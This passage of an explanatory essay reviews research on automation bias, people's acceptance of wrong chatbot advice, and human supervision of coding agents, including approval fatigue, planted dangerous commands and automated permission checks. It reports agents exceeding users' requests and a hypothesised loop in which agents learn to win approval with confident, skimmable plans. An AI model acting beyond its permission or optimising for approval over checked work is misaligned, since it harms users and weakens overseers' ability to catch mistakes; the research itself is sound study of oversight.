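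On average, the students thought that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so excessive trust does not fully explain their errors. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Having the aid did not free students to track the moving target any more accurately than the group without it.

A second experiment, with 144 students, tested whether working with a colleague would reduce errors. Pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to the screen to remind students to check every instruction also made no measurable difference.

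### Why people accept wrong advice

The simplest explanation is that people would rather avoid the effort of checking. Skitka points out that they may never look at the other information, or may look at it and give it too little weight. A clearer display might help people who read a gauge but discount it, though it would do little for people who never look.

People may also take fluency as a sign of accuracy. A colleague's hesitation gives some warning that they might be wrong, but language models usually write just as smoothly when they are wrong as when they are right. Wharton Executive Education (2026) quotes the researcher Steven Shaw describing AI as speaking with confidence and giving "few markers of doubt". This explanation is plausible but needs more evidence. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) found no study that directly tested whether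 fluent language makes automation bias more likely.

People may also be more likely to accept a machine's answer if they see it before forming their own, because they have nothing to compare it with and may look mainly for reasons to agree. This would be a form of anchoring, and some designers try to prevent it by asking people to answer first.

Part of the problem may have little to do with machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

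### Cognitive surrender

The largest recent experiments on this question used an ordinary chatbot. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 participants seven reasoning puzzles that tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

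Participants with access to the chatbot could consult it as much as they liked or ignore it. Shaw and Nave had given it hidden instructions, so that on each puzzle it randomly gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. They call uncritical acceptance of its answers "cognitive surrender", as distinct from cognitive offloading, in which people keep thinking about the task themselves.

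The first study had 359 participants, a third of whom worked without the chatbot:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Two figures circulate for how often people accepted the wrong answers, and both are correct. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time in the first study and 73.2% of the time across all three studies. The lower figure includes people who were paid for correct answers, and they followed wrong advice less often. Both figures leave out the puzzles on which participants never opened the chatbot, which were nearly half of the total. With those puzzles included, participants in the first study followed the chatbot's wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles for which it had one ready.

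Even in these cases, following the chatbot was not always harmful. Its wrong answer was one that people often reach by themselves, and participants without the chatbot solved only about 46% of the puzzles. Suppose participants consulted the chatbot on 100 puzzles and it was wrong each time. If they were as able as the group without it, they would have solved about 46 alone. With the chatbot, they rejected its answer on about 20, so they could have solved at most 20. The wrong advice therefore led to at least 26 fewer correct answers, but in most of the 80 cases where they followed it, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

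For the same reason, following the chatbot's wrong answer is weak evidence that someone stopped thinking. Shaw and Nave count it as surrender even if the participant worked on the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then found that the chatbot agreed.

Their results also show that a poor adviser can be useful. Participants with access to the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 46% for people without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Based on the figures in the table, the two groups would have done equally well if the chatbot had been right only 36% of the time. This threshold would probably have been higher if the chatbot's mistakes had differed from the ones people make themselves.

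The result for confidence is more worrying, because people who are confident in a wrong answer have little reason to check it later. Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, and their confidence did not fall measurably when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

### Time pressure and rewards

In the second study, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Participants consulted the chatbot on 50% of puzzles under time pressure and 54% without, and followed its wrong answers at similar rates (72% and 75%). Shaw and Nave had expected people in a hurry to rely on it more. Time pressure lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points when the chatbot was available and 14 points when it was not.

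Rewards and feedback had a larger effect. In the third study, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart.

But the rewards and feedback improved people's unaided work as well, which changes how useful the chatbot was:

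| Condition | Control | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| All puzzles with chatbot | 49.6% | 63.3% |

Participants in the control group did better with the chatbot than without it. Those who received rewards and feedback did about equally well either way. Wrong advice from the chatbot lowered their accuracy by 19 percentage points, compared with 12 in the control group, because their unaided accuracy was higher. The unaided figures are less precise than the others, since each participant answered only one puzzle without the chatbot. The study cannot show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because participants got both or neither.

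This evidence comes from single sessions of short puzzles with small stakes, so participants could not learn over weeks that an assistant was unreliable, as a regular user might.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Professionals with years of experience also follow wrong advice. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked. They were given suggestions from a simulated system that they believed was a new AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

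| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The drop may overstate the damage, because correct suggestions could have raised the middle-column figures above what the readers would have scored alone. The readings also had no clinical consequences, and the simulated system was wrong far more often than real ones. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how many cancers they would misjudge because of it in a real clinic.

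An AI's failure to flag a cancer can mislead radiologists too. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The additional misses are omission errors, like those of the students whose monitoring aid failed to announce an event. The study was small, and its cases included an unusually high proportion of AI errors.

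Knowing about AI does not reliably protect people from accepting bad advice. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's suggestions on three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The training may still have helped, because the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

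In Skitka's second experiment, students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. But both groups missed just as many events that the machine did not announce. Training may therefore help people question a machine's instructions without helping them notice events it misses.

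### When people rely too little

People also ignore machines that would have helped them. Psychologists call one form of this algorithm aversion. Shaw and Nave cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. They also cite Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), who found that people frequently prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's on structured tasks. These findings are compatible because a person may favour the machine at first and abandon it after an error.

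Shaw and Nave's third study is some evidence against a general aversion. Participants learned from feedback when the chatbot had misled them, yet they followed its correct answers 92% of the time, compared with 88% in the control group.

In the second study, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never. Those of them without a time limit solved 51.5% of the puzzles, about the same as regular users, who solved 80% when the chatbot was right and 20% when it was wrong. The chatbot was so unreliable that avoiding it did not lower their scores on average. If it had always been right, avoiding it could have lowered their scores by nearly 30 percentage points.

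A trial of medical diagnosis seems to show a loss of this kind. Goh and colleagues, whose work Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose complex written cases with their usual resources, or with those resources plus GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so GPT-4 may have helped modestly but probably did not help much. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

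Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. They also suggest that physicians wrote ineffective prompts, and a physician who never received the right diagnosis could not have benefited from deferring to it. The trial tested neither explanation, so it does not show that physicians ignored good advice out of pride or habit. Because GPT-4 is far behind current models, the 92% is mainly of historical interest.

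AI has helped doctors much more when they could easily check its advice. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests that the difference depends on how hard the advice is to check. A radiologist can look again at a region the software has marked, but a physician checking a complex diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it would explain why doctors can rely on a machine too much in one setting and gain little from it in another.

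### Whether to defer to a better machine

The phone customer's policy would suit anyone who cannot tell when a more accurate machine is wrong. Shaw and Nave themselves accept that surrender can be the best policy in some settings. On this view, many of the errors in the experiments above are acceptable because relying on the machine produces more correct answers overall, as it did for the students with the monitoring aid.

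The argument for not checking gets stronger as machines improve, because checking causes mistakes too. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases for a household and gets 50 wrong. If someone checks them all, catches 30 of the mistakes and wrongly overturns 19 (2%) of the 950 good choices, the household ends up with 11 more good purchases. If the agent improves until it gets only ten wrong, the same person, checking at the same rates, catches six mistakes and wrongly overturns about 20 good choices. Checking then leaves the household worse off, unless the mistakes it prevents are more than about three times as costly as the ones it introduces.

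This argument holds only if the machine has been measured to be better at the kind of case in question, its mistakes are not much more serious than the person's, and the person cannot recognise the machine's mistakes. It does not apply to the students in the flight simulator, who could have recognised the mistakes by checking gauges that they knew were always right.

### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting in 2026 is a good test of the argument because the machine's advantage is well documented. Google DeepMind's weather model predicts a storm's track (where it will go) and its intensity. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through early September the model's track forecasts beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by as much as 30% at five days ahead. They had also beaten the official forecasts over most time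 ranges in 2025.

Three days before Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. Two leading physics-based systems put landfall too far west and at least a day too late, according to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). A forecaster who had overruled DeepMind's model in favour of the older systems would have warned the wrong stretch of coast.

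This supports deferring to DeepMind's model on a storm's track, but less so on its intensity. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the center's blend of several models predicted Isaias's strength better than DeepMind's model did. Over the season to early September, DeepMind's model only matched the official intensity forecasts. A European AI model had done well on track in 2025 but was worse at predicting intensity than simple historical averages. A policy of deferring to AI is therefore incomplete, because someone has to decide which AI to follow and for which predictions.

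In 2026 the center added DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts that its specialists consult, so the comparison is between the model and an official forecast that already draws on it. The figures suggest that the specialists would have had smaller track errors on average if they had published the model's track unchanged.

The public needs consistent forecasts as well as accurate ones. Models can shift a storm's predicted path sharply every six or 12 hours, while forecasters move theirs gradually until they are confident that the change is real. Lowry notes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than the official forecast, but its predicted track initially shifted far more. A slightly less accurate forecast that does not reverse overnight may be more useful to a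 county that has to order an evacuation.

Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, argues that specialists matter more than ever. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), he says that they examine live aircraft and satellite data to judge a storm's current structure and decide which models best capture it. His claim is plausible, but the results do not support it for storm tracks, and he has an obvious interest in making it. The center could test the claim by recording each change specialists make to the model's forecast and scoring those changes separately.

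Such a test matters because forecasters have few other ways to tell when the model is wrong. Lowry told Meszaros that forecasters don't know why the model gets a forecast right or wrong. If they can't see an error coming, overruling the model on instinct will probably make the forecast worse.

### What someone who always defers contributes

A person who always accepts a machine's answer adds nothing to the accuracy of the choice. The students with the monitoring aid came close to this, since they scored 88.7 on average and the aid alone was right 88 times in 100. Such a person can still be useful in other ways, such as deciding what to ask, explaining the result to the people affected or turning a storm track into an evacuation plan. But an organisation that counts them as a second check on the machine is mistaken. If a second radiologist always agrees with the software, for example, the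 clinic is paying for a second reading of each mammogram that adds no independent check.

When no available evidence would reveal a machine's mistake, a person who defers to it does no worse than one who tries to check. But a person who always defers will also miss the mistakes that a gauge, a road sign or the image itself would have revealed. This is a serious weakness when those mistakes do the most harm, even if they are rare.

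Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers compared its predictions with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. As Sánchez points out, clinicians who see alerts one patient at a time cannot judge how well a model works across a population, so even a careful doctor could have used it for months without learning how poor it was. Hurricane forecasters can check DeepMind's predictions of a storm's path against the actual path within days, which gives them much better grounds for deferring to those predictions than the hospitals had for trusting the sepsis model.

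## Supervising agents that act

A hurricane forecaster can leave a bad prediction out of the official forecast, but a software agent acts on its own choices unless a person stops it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes an approver, who gives or refuses permission for consequential actions, from an observer, who can read the agent's activity logs and switch it off in an emergency. Both can make the same kinds of error as the students in the simulated cockpit. Approving a harmful command is a commission error, and failing to interrupt an agent that has gone wrong is an omission error.

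Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write software, edit files and run commands for their users. Users have to check more than the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code. An agent's permission request may not reveal these effects either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, although approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

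Interrupting an agent can be difficult too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found five that users could not easily steer once a task had started.

### The ironies of automation

Psychologists recognised the difficulties of supervising automated systems long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating most of a task can make the remaining human part harder. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where a person monitored the computers in control.

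In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argues that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to operators. The operator therefore has to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires practice, and operators who only watch get little of it. They usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal. They also need to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the plant's current state. An operator who suddenly has to replace a computer must act on very little information.

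Monitoring is hard because human attention is limited. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but somebody then has to notice if it fails. They can also make operators keep a log of the readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

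Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge the system's decisions. Companies install a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, then ask a person to check its decisions. The operator can only ask whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task" where human judgement was already inadequate. She concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

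People who have been watching an automated system, rather than controlling it, are slower to notice a failure, understand it and regain control. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Air France Flight 447 is a well-known example. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying on autopilot from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots in control while the captain rested. Neither had been trained to fly the plane by hand at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed and slowed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The speed readings recovered within about a minute and a stall warning sounded repeatedly, but French investigators found that the crew never recognised the stall. The plane hit the sea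 less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The co-pilots had to take over without warning, in abnormal conditions, using a skill they had hardly practised, while also working out the state of the plane. But poor instrument design also contributed. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings. It started again when the pilots lowered the nose, so the correct response seemed to make things worse. A single accident also cannot show that autopilots make flying more dangerous overall.

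The user of a coding agent rarely has so little time. They can usually stop the agent and think, and can often undo its mistakes by restoring an earlier version of the files. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for any process that is cheap and simple to shut down. Her argument therefore applies most strongly to actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a database. But even with plenty of time, a user who takes over from an agent may have to reconstruct what it did over hundreds of steps.

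### How people share decisions with coding agents

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

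Each user instruction led to about 10 agent actions on average. The average was about 8 when users kept most of the execution decisions and about 16 when they left most of the planning to the agent.

People who knew more about the task delegated more per instruction. An expert's typical instruction set off 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts' sessions also ended more often in success that the researchers could verify, such as code passing its tests. Delegating a lot is therefore not in itself a sign of weak ability or poor supervision.

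The 70% figure probably overstates how much control users have. It counts small and large decisions equally, and a single execution decision, such as running a command that erases a database, can matter more than the whole plan. The agent may also have led users to decisions that they state as their own. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. 86% of the time, they chose the option that the researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favour. Because the assignment was random, the analysts' own preferences cannot easily explain such a high rate.

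### Lost vigilance or better-placed attention

An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at how supervision changes with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with roughly 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work that follows one instruction.)

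On a favourable reading, experienced users have stopped checking routine steps and watch for signs of trouble instead. But interruptions could increase even if people were paying less attention overall, because users who approve everything automatically can only stop a command they dislike by interrupting, while new users can refuse permission.

The rate per turn can also mislead if experienced users give the agent longer turns. Suppose their turns contain 12 actions and new users' turns contain five, the same difference as between experts and novices in the later study. New users would then interrupt once per 100 actions, and experienced users 0.75 times.

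The increase in automatic approval also does not prove that people became careless. Claude Code's default settings at the time required approval for each action, and the study notes that some users may have changed them to suit their preferences as they got to know the product. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who try the agent a few times and leave.

Surveys provide some evidence for both readings. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges, which suggests that many people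 focus on the riskier actions.

In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, giving agents more latitude went with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons. None of the 110 comparisons between latitude and safeguards showed a reliable link. These results offer little evidence that people who gave agents more latitude were redirecting their attention to checking the remaining requests more closely or using more safeguards.

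Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not reliably more careful about approving its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices were more likely than others to do this (70% compared with 43%). Wu and colleagues did not observe the developers at work, so some of these differences may reflect how willing people were to admit to carelessness.

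To find out whether experience makes people better or worse at supervising an agent, researchers could use usage data to compare how many of the agent's mistakes new and experienced users miss. The rate at which users interrupt the agent cannot show this, because it includes unnecessary interruptions and leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in people's attention to permission requests after they have seen many of them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of requests, and gave approval fatigue as a reason to change how Claude Code asks for permission. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

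A high approval rate does not prove that people are inattentive. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them. The rate could also rise because the agent improves.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, a much higher share than of commands. This suggests that they do not approve everything out of habit. However, the comparison does not show how many commands they should have refused, because a plan gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject one merely to ask for changes. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, while 34% said that it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

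In Anthropic's August data, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had set the agent to proceed without asking. These reports show that automatic approval can lead to harm, but not how often, because people do not report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

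### Planted commands

To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission requests.

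Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had no stake in the code they were working on, and might have been more careful with their own. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the result supported a change it was about to make. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Unless the researchers chose the command's position at random, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

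Two other tests produced much higher detection rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approved or refused an agent's commands under time pressure.

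| Test | Bad actions among those shown | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One in a session | 13.6% |
| Yan's participants who approved each action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Players of Wauters's game | About 34% | About 66% |

People refused far more of the bad actions in the two tests where such actions were common. Bainbridge's account of vigilance would predict this, and dangerous commands are rare in ordinary work. However, the tests also differed in other ways. Wauters's players knew they were looking for threats, and Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of technical commands. Some of Yan's participants may also have been happy to approve actions they had not requested, such as buying travel insurance for $12.

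Yan's results also suggest that too many requests are not the whole problem. Another group set rules in advance for whether the agent could always take a kind of action, had to ask first or could never take it. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and received 11 requests on average instead of 18. Yet when the agent asked to take actions they hadn't requested, they approved 67% of them, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve everything. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which requests they saw. Still, people who wanted the agent to ask first did not necessarily refuse actions they hadn't requested.

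*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if a person's approvals are only a formality, the agent has more latitude in practice than the organisation's policy states. The organisation may not realise this. A bank, for example, might believe that someone checks every payment when in fact the agent is making payments on its own.

### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

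In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues combine Bainbridge's ironies with recent research on AI. Their argument has four main premises:

- Agents make mistakes that neither testing before release nor checking the final output will reliably catch, so people have to supervise them as they work.
- Supervision requires attention, critical judgement, knowledge of the task and awareness of what the agent is doing, all of which extended use of automated systems weakens.
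- Current agents make this worse by giving users too much to read and too many actions to approve.
- Developers may train or evaluate agents using the approvals of weakened supervisors, which would make later agents harder to supervise.

They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their paper also sets out several objections and answers them.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the optimistic view that supervision will become unnecessary because developers will eventually make agents that reliably do what people want. They argue that nobody has demonstrated the necessary advances, and that a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. Their argument is convincing for current agents. If future agents make fewer mistakes, supervision will prevent less harm, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to notice because people see so few.

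One objection to the claim that using agents weakens people is that the effects are modest and users will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, which the user must authorise while keeping track of a plan in progress. They also cite users' accounts of losing focus and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They add that agents are improving faster than cognitive scientists can study them.

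This answer shows that supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, but not that people can't adapt. The essay writers were not supervising agents, and the slow pace of research isn't evidence of how quickly users learn. Users interrupt agents more as they gain experience, which could itself be a form of adaptation.

Mitchell and colleagues also combine temporary and lasting effects. Someone who stops reading requests after an hour may be fully alert the next morning. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is evidence that the testers' attention declined within a session, but it doesn't show that they became worse supervisors afterwards. To support Mitchell and colleagues' slogan, studies would have to follow the same people over months and test how well they supervise.

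Others might accept that current agents are hard to supervise but think clearer explanations and better records can solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and propose changes to software as well as to how organisations arrange the work. They doubt that software alone is enough, because tired people may not read an explanation and may trust the agent more merely because it gave one. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the agent's changes were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review. This offers some support for better displays, but careful developers may simply be more likely to inspect such comparisons.

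The feedback loop is the most original part of the argument. Suppose a tired user approves any plan that comes with a confident summary. If the developer counts each approval as a success and trains the agent to get more of them, the agent will tend to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users then examine the plans even less, and their approvals become an even worse measure of quality. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever developers reward approval instead of well-checked work.

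One reply is that training agents on people's preferences can support good supervision, because users can give low ratings to outputs that undermine it. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people often prefer fluent and agreeable outputs even when these make them less sceptical. This is a good answer, but it shows only that the loop could occur, and they describe it as potential. They also observe that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which they take as a sign that human feedback will become a weaker corrective. But this would also weaken the loop, because fewer tired approvals would influence training.

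The argument is strong on the demands of supervision and on declining attention during long sessions. The evidence that supervisors suffer lasting harm is weaker. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis, which developers could test by comparing approvals with independent checks of the agents' work.

### Replacing human approval with an automated check

If people catch so few dangerous commands, a company can reasonably use software to look for them instead. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, so users no longer have to approve every action. In the company's test, the check stopped 89% of the planted commands.

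On those figures, the testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands and the automated check let through 11%. An agent would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands under the check for the same number to get through. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the check. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose which mode to work in and may have picked different modes for different tasks.

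The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses called for firm boundaries, visible actions or reversible effects.

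The check could make each action safer and still make people more dependent on agents. They would lose little of their ability to spot dangerous commands, since Anthropic's testers caught only about one in seven, but they would probably delegate more. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise users who adopt the check complete about 25% more code changes. A firm that plans its staffing and deadlines around this output would struggle if it lost the check, because it would have to let agents run unchecked or go back to working more slowly. The same company supplies both the agent and the check, so an outage or a price rise could affect both at once.

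A defender of the check can reply that this dependence is worth accepting, like a patient's dependence on a pacemaker. People could also spend the time they save examining plans, which they seem more willing to question. This is plausible, but a user who approves a plan and returns hours later will know less about how the agent carried it out. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. If they review little else, they will have little practice for these high-stakes reviews.

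## Whether skilled people lose skills they stop using

People who stop practising a skill usually get worse at it, but some skills last for years while others fade within months. Anyone who leaves part of a task to a software agent gives up some practice, so research on forgetting helps show what they might lose. Researchers have also tested how well pilots and doctors who were used to automation worked without it, and the results for doctors conflict.

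### What counts as deskilling

Deskilling means losing a skill one already had. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes it from never-skilling, in which a person fails to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it, and from mis-skilling, in which a person learns a machine's mistakes as good practice. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey about lung medicine, defines deskilling as the loss of existing skill because automation has reduced independent practice.

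A lower score without the machine is therefore not enough to show deskilling. The loan officer whose unaided score fell from 70 to 64 may have lost skill, but the drop could have other causes, which researchers can test for by trying to bring the score back up.

| Possible reason for the lower score | What should restore it |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | Rest |
| Lower motivation | A reason to try harder, such as payment for correct answers |
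| Altered habits, such as waiting for a prompt | A reminder, or a few days without the machine |
| A changed job, with harder cases or less time | A test on the old cases at the old pace |
| Lost skill | Retraining or renewed practice |

Unaided performance can fall too quickly for forgetting to explain it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who lost access to AI after using it for about ten minutes performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI users had come to expect immediate answers, which would be a change in motivation. The comparison group may also have had an advantage because it had spent those minutes practising alone.

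### Which skills fade fastest

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. People had lost almost nothing immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice, their average performance was 1.4 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person at that point does worse than about 92% of people who have just finished training. Physical skills lasted better than cognitive ones, and people kept their speed better than their accuracy.

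Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found the greatest decay in tasks that require moderate thought and little physical effort. Skill at tasks with a definite beginning and end, such as working through a checklist, decayed more than skill at continuous tasks such as steering. Many of the office tasks that people now give to agents, such as reconciling an account, are mostly mental and follow set steps, so they are probably easy to forget. But complex tasks showed only modest decay, so people do not necessarily lose the most mentally demanding skills first.

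A simple curve shows how much the kind of skill can matter:

skill after t months = floor + (starting skill − floor) × ½^(t / half-life)

A skill's floor is the score it never drops below, and its half-life is the number of months it takes to lose half of the score above that floor. Suppose someone starts with a score of 90 in both a physical skill and a cognitive skill. The physical skill has a floor of 70 and a half-life of 12 months, while the cognitive skill has a floor of 40 and a half-life of four months.

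| Months without practice | Physical skill | Cognitive skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 86 | 65 |
| 12 | 80 | 46 |
| 24 | 75 | 41 |

These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to establish. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) notes that earlier reviews drew on a modest number of studies, most covering short periods. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) says there is still no definitive answer to how much skill people keep after a period of disuse.

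The timing of practice matters because, on this curve, most of the cognitive loss happens in the first few months. Someone who waits a year before practising again has already lost nearly everything they are going to lose. If practising every four months fully restored the skill, it would never fall below 65.

The curve also assumes that practice stops completely. People who work with a machine may still do the task occasionally, or follow the machine's work closely enough to keep thinking it through.

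### Airline pilots without their automation

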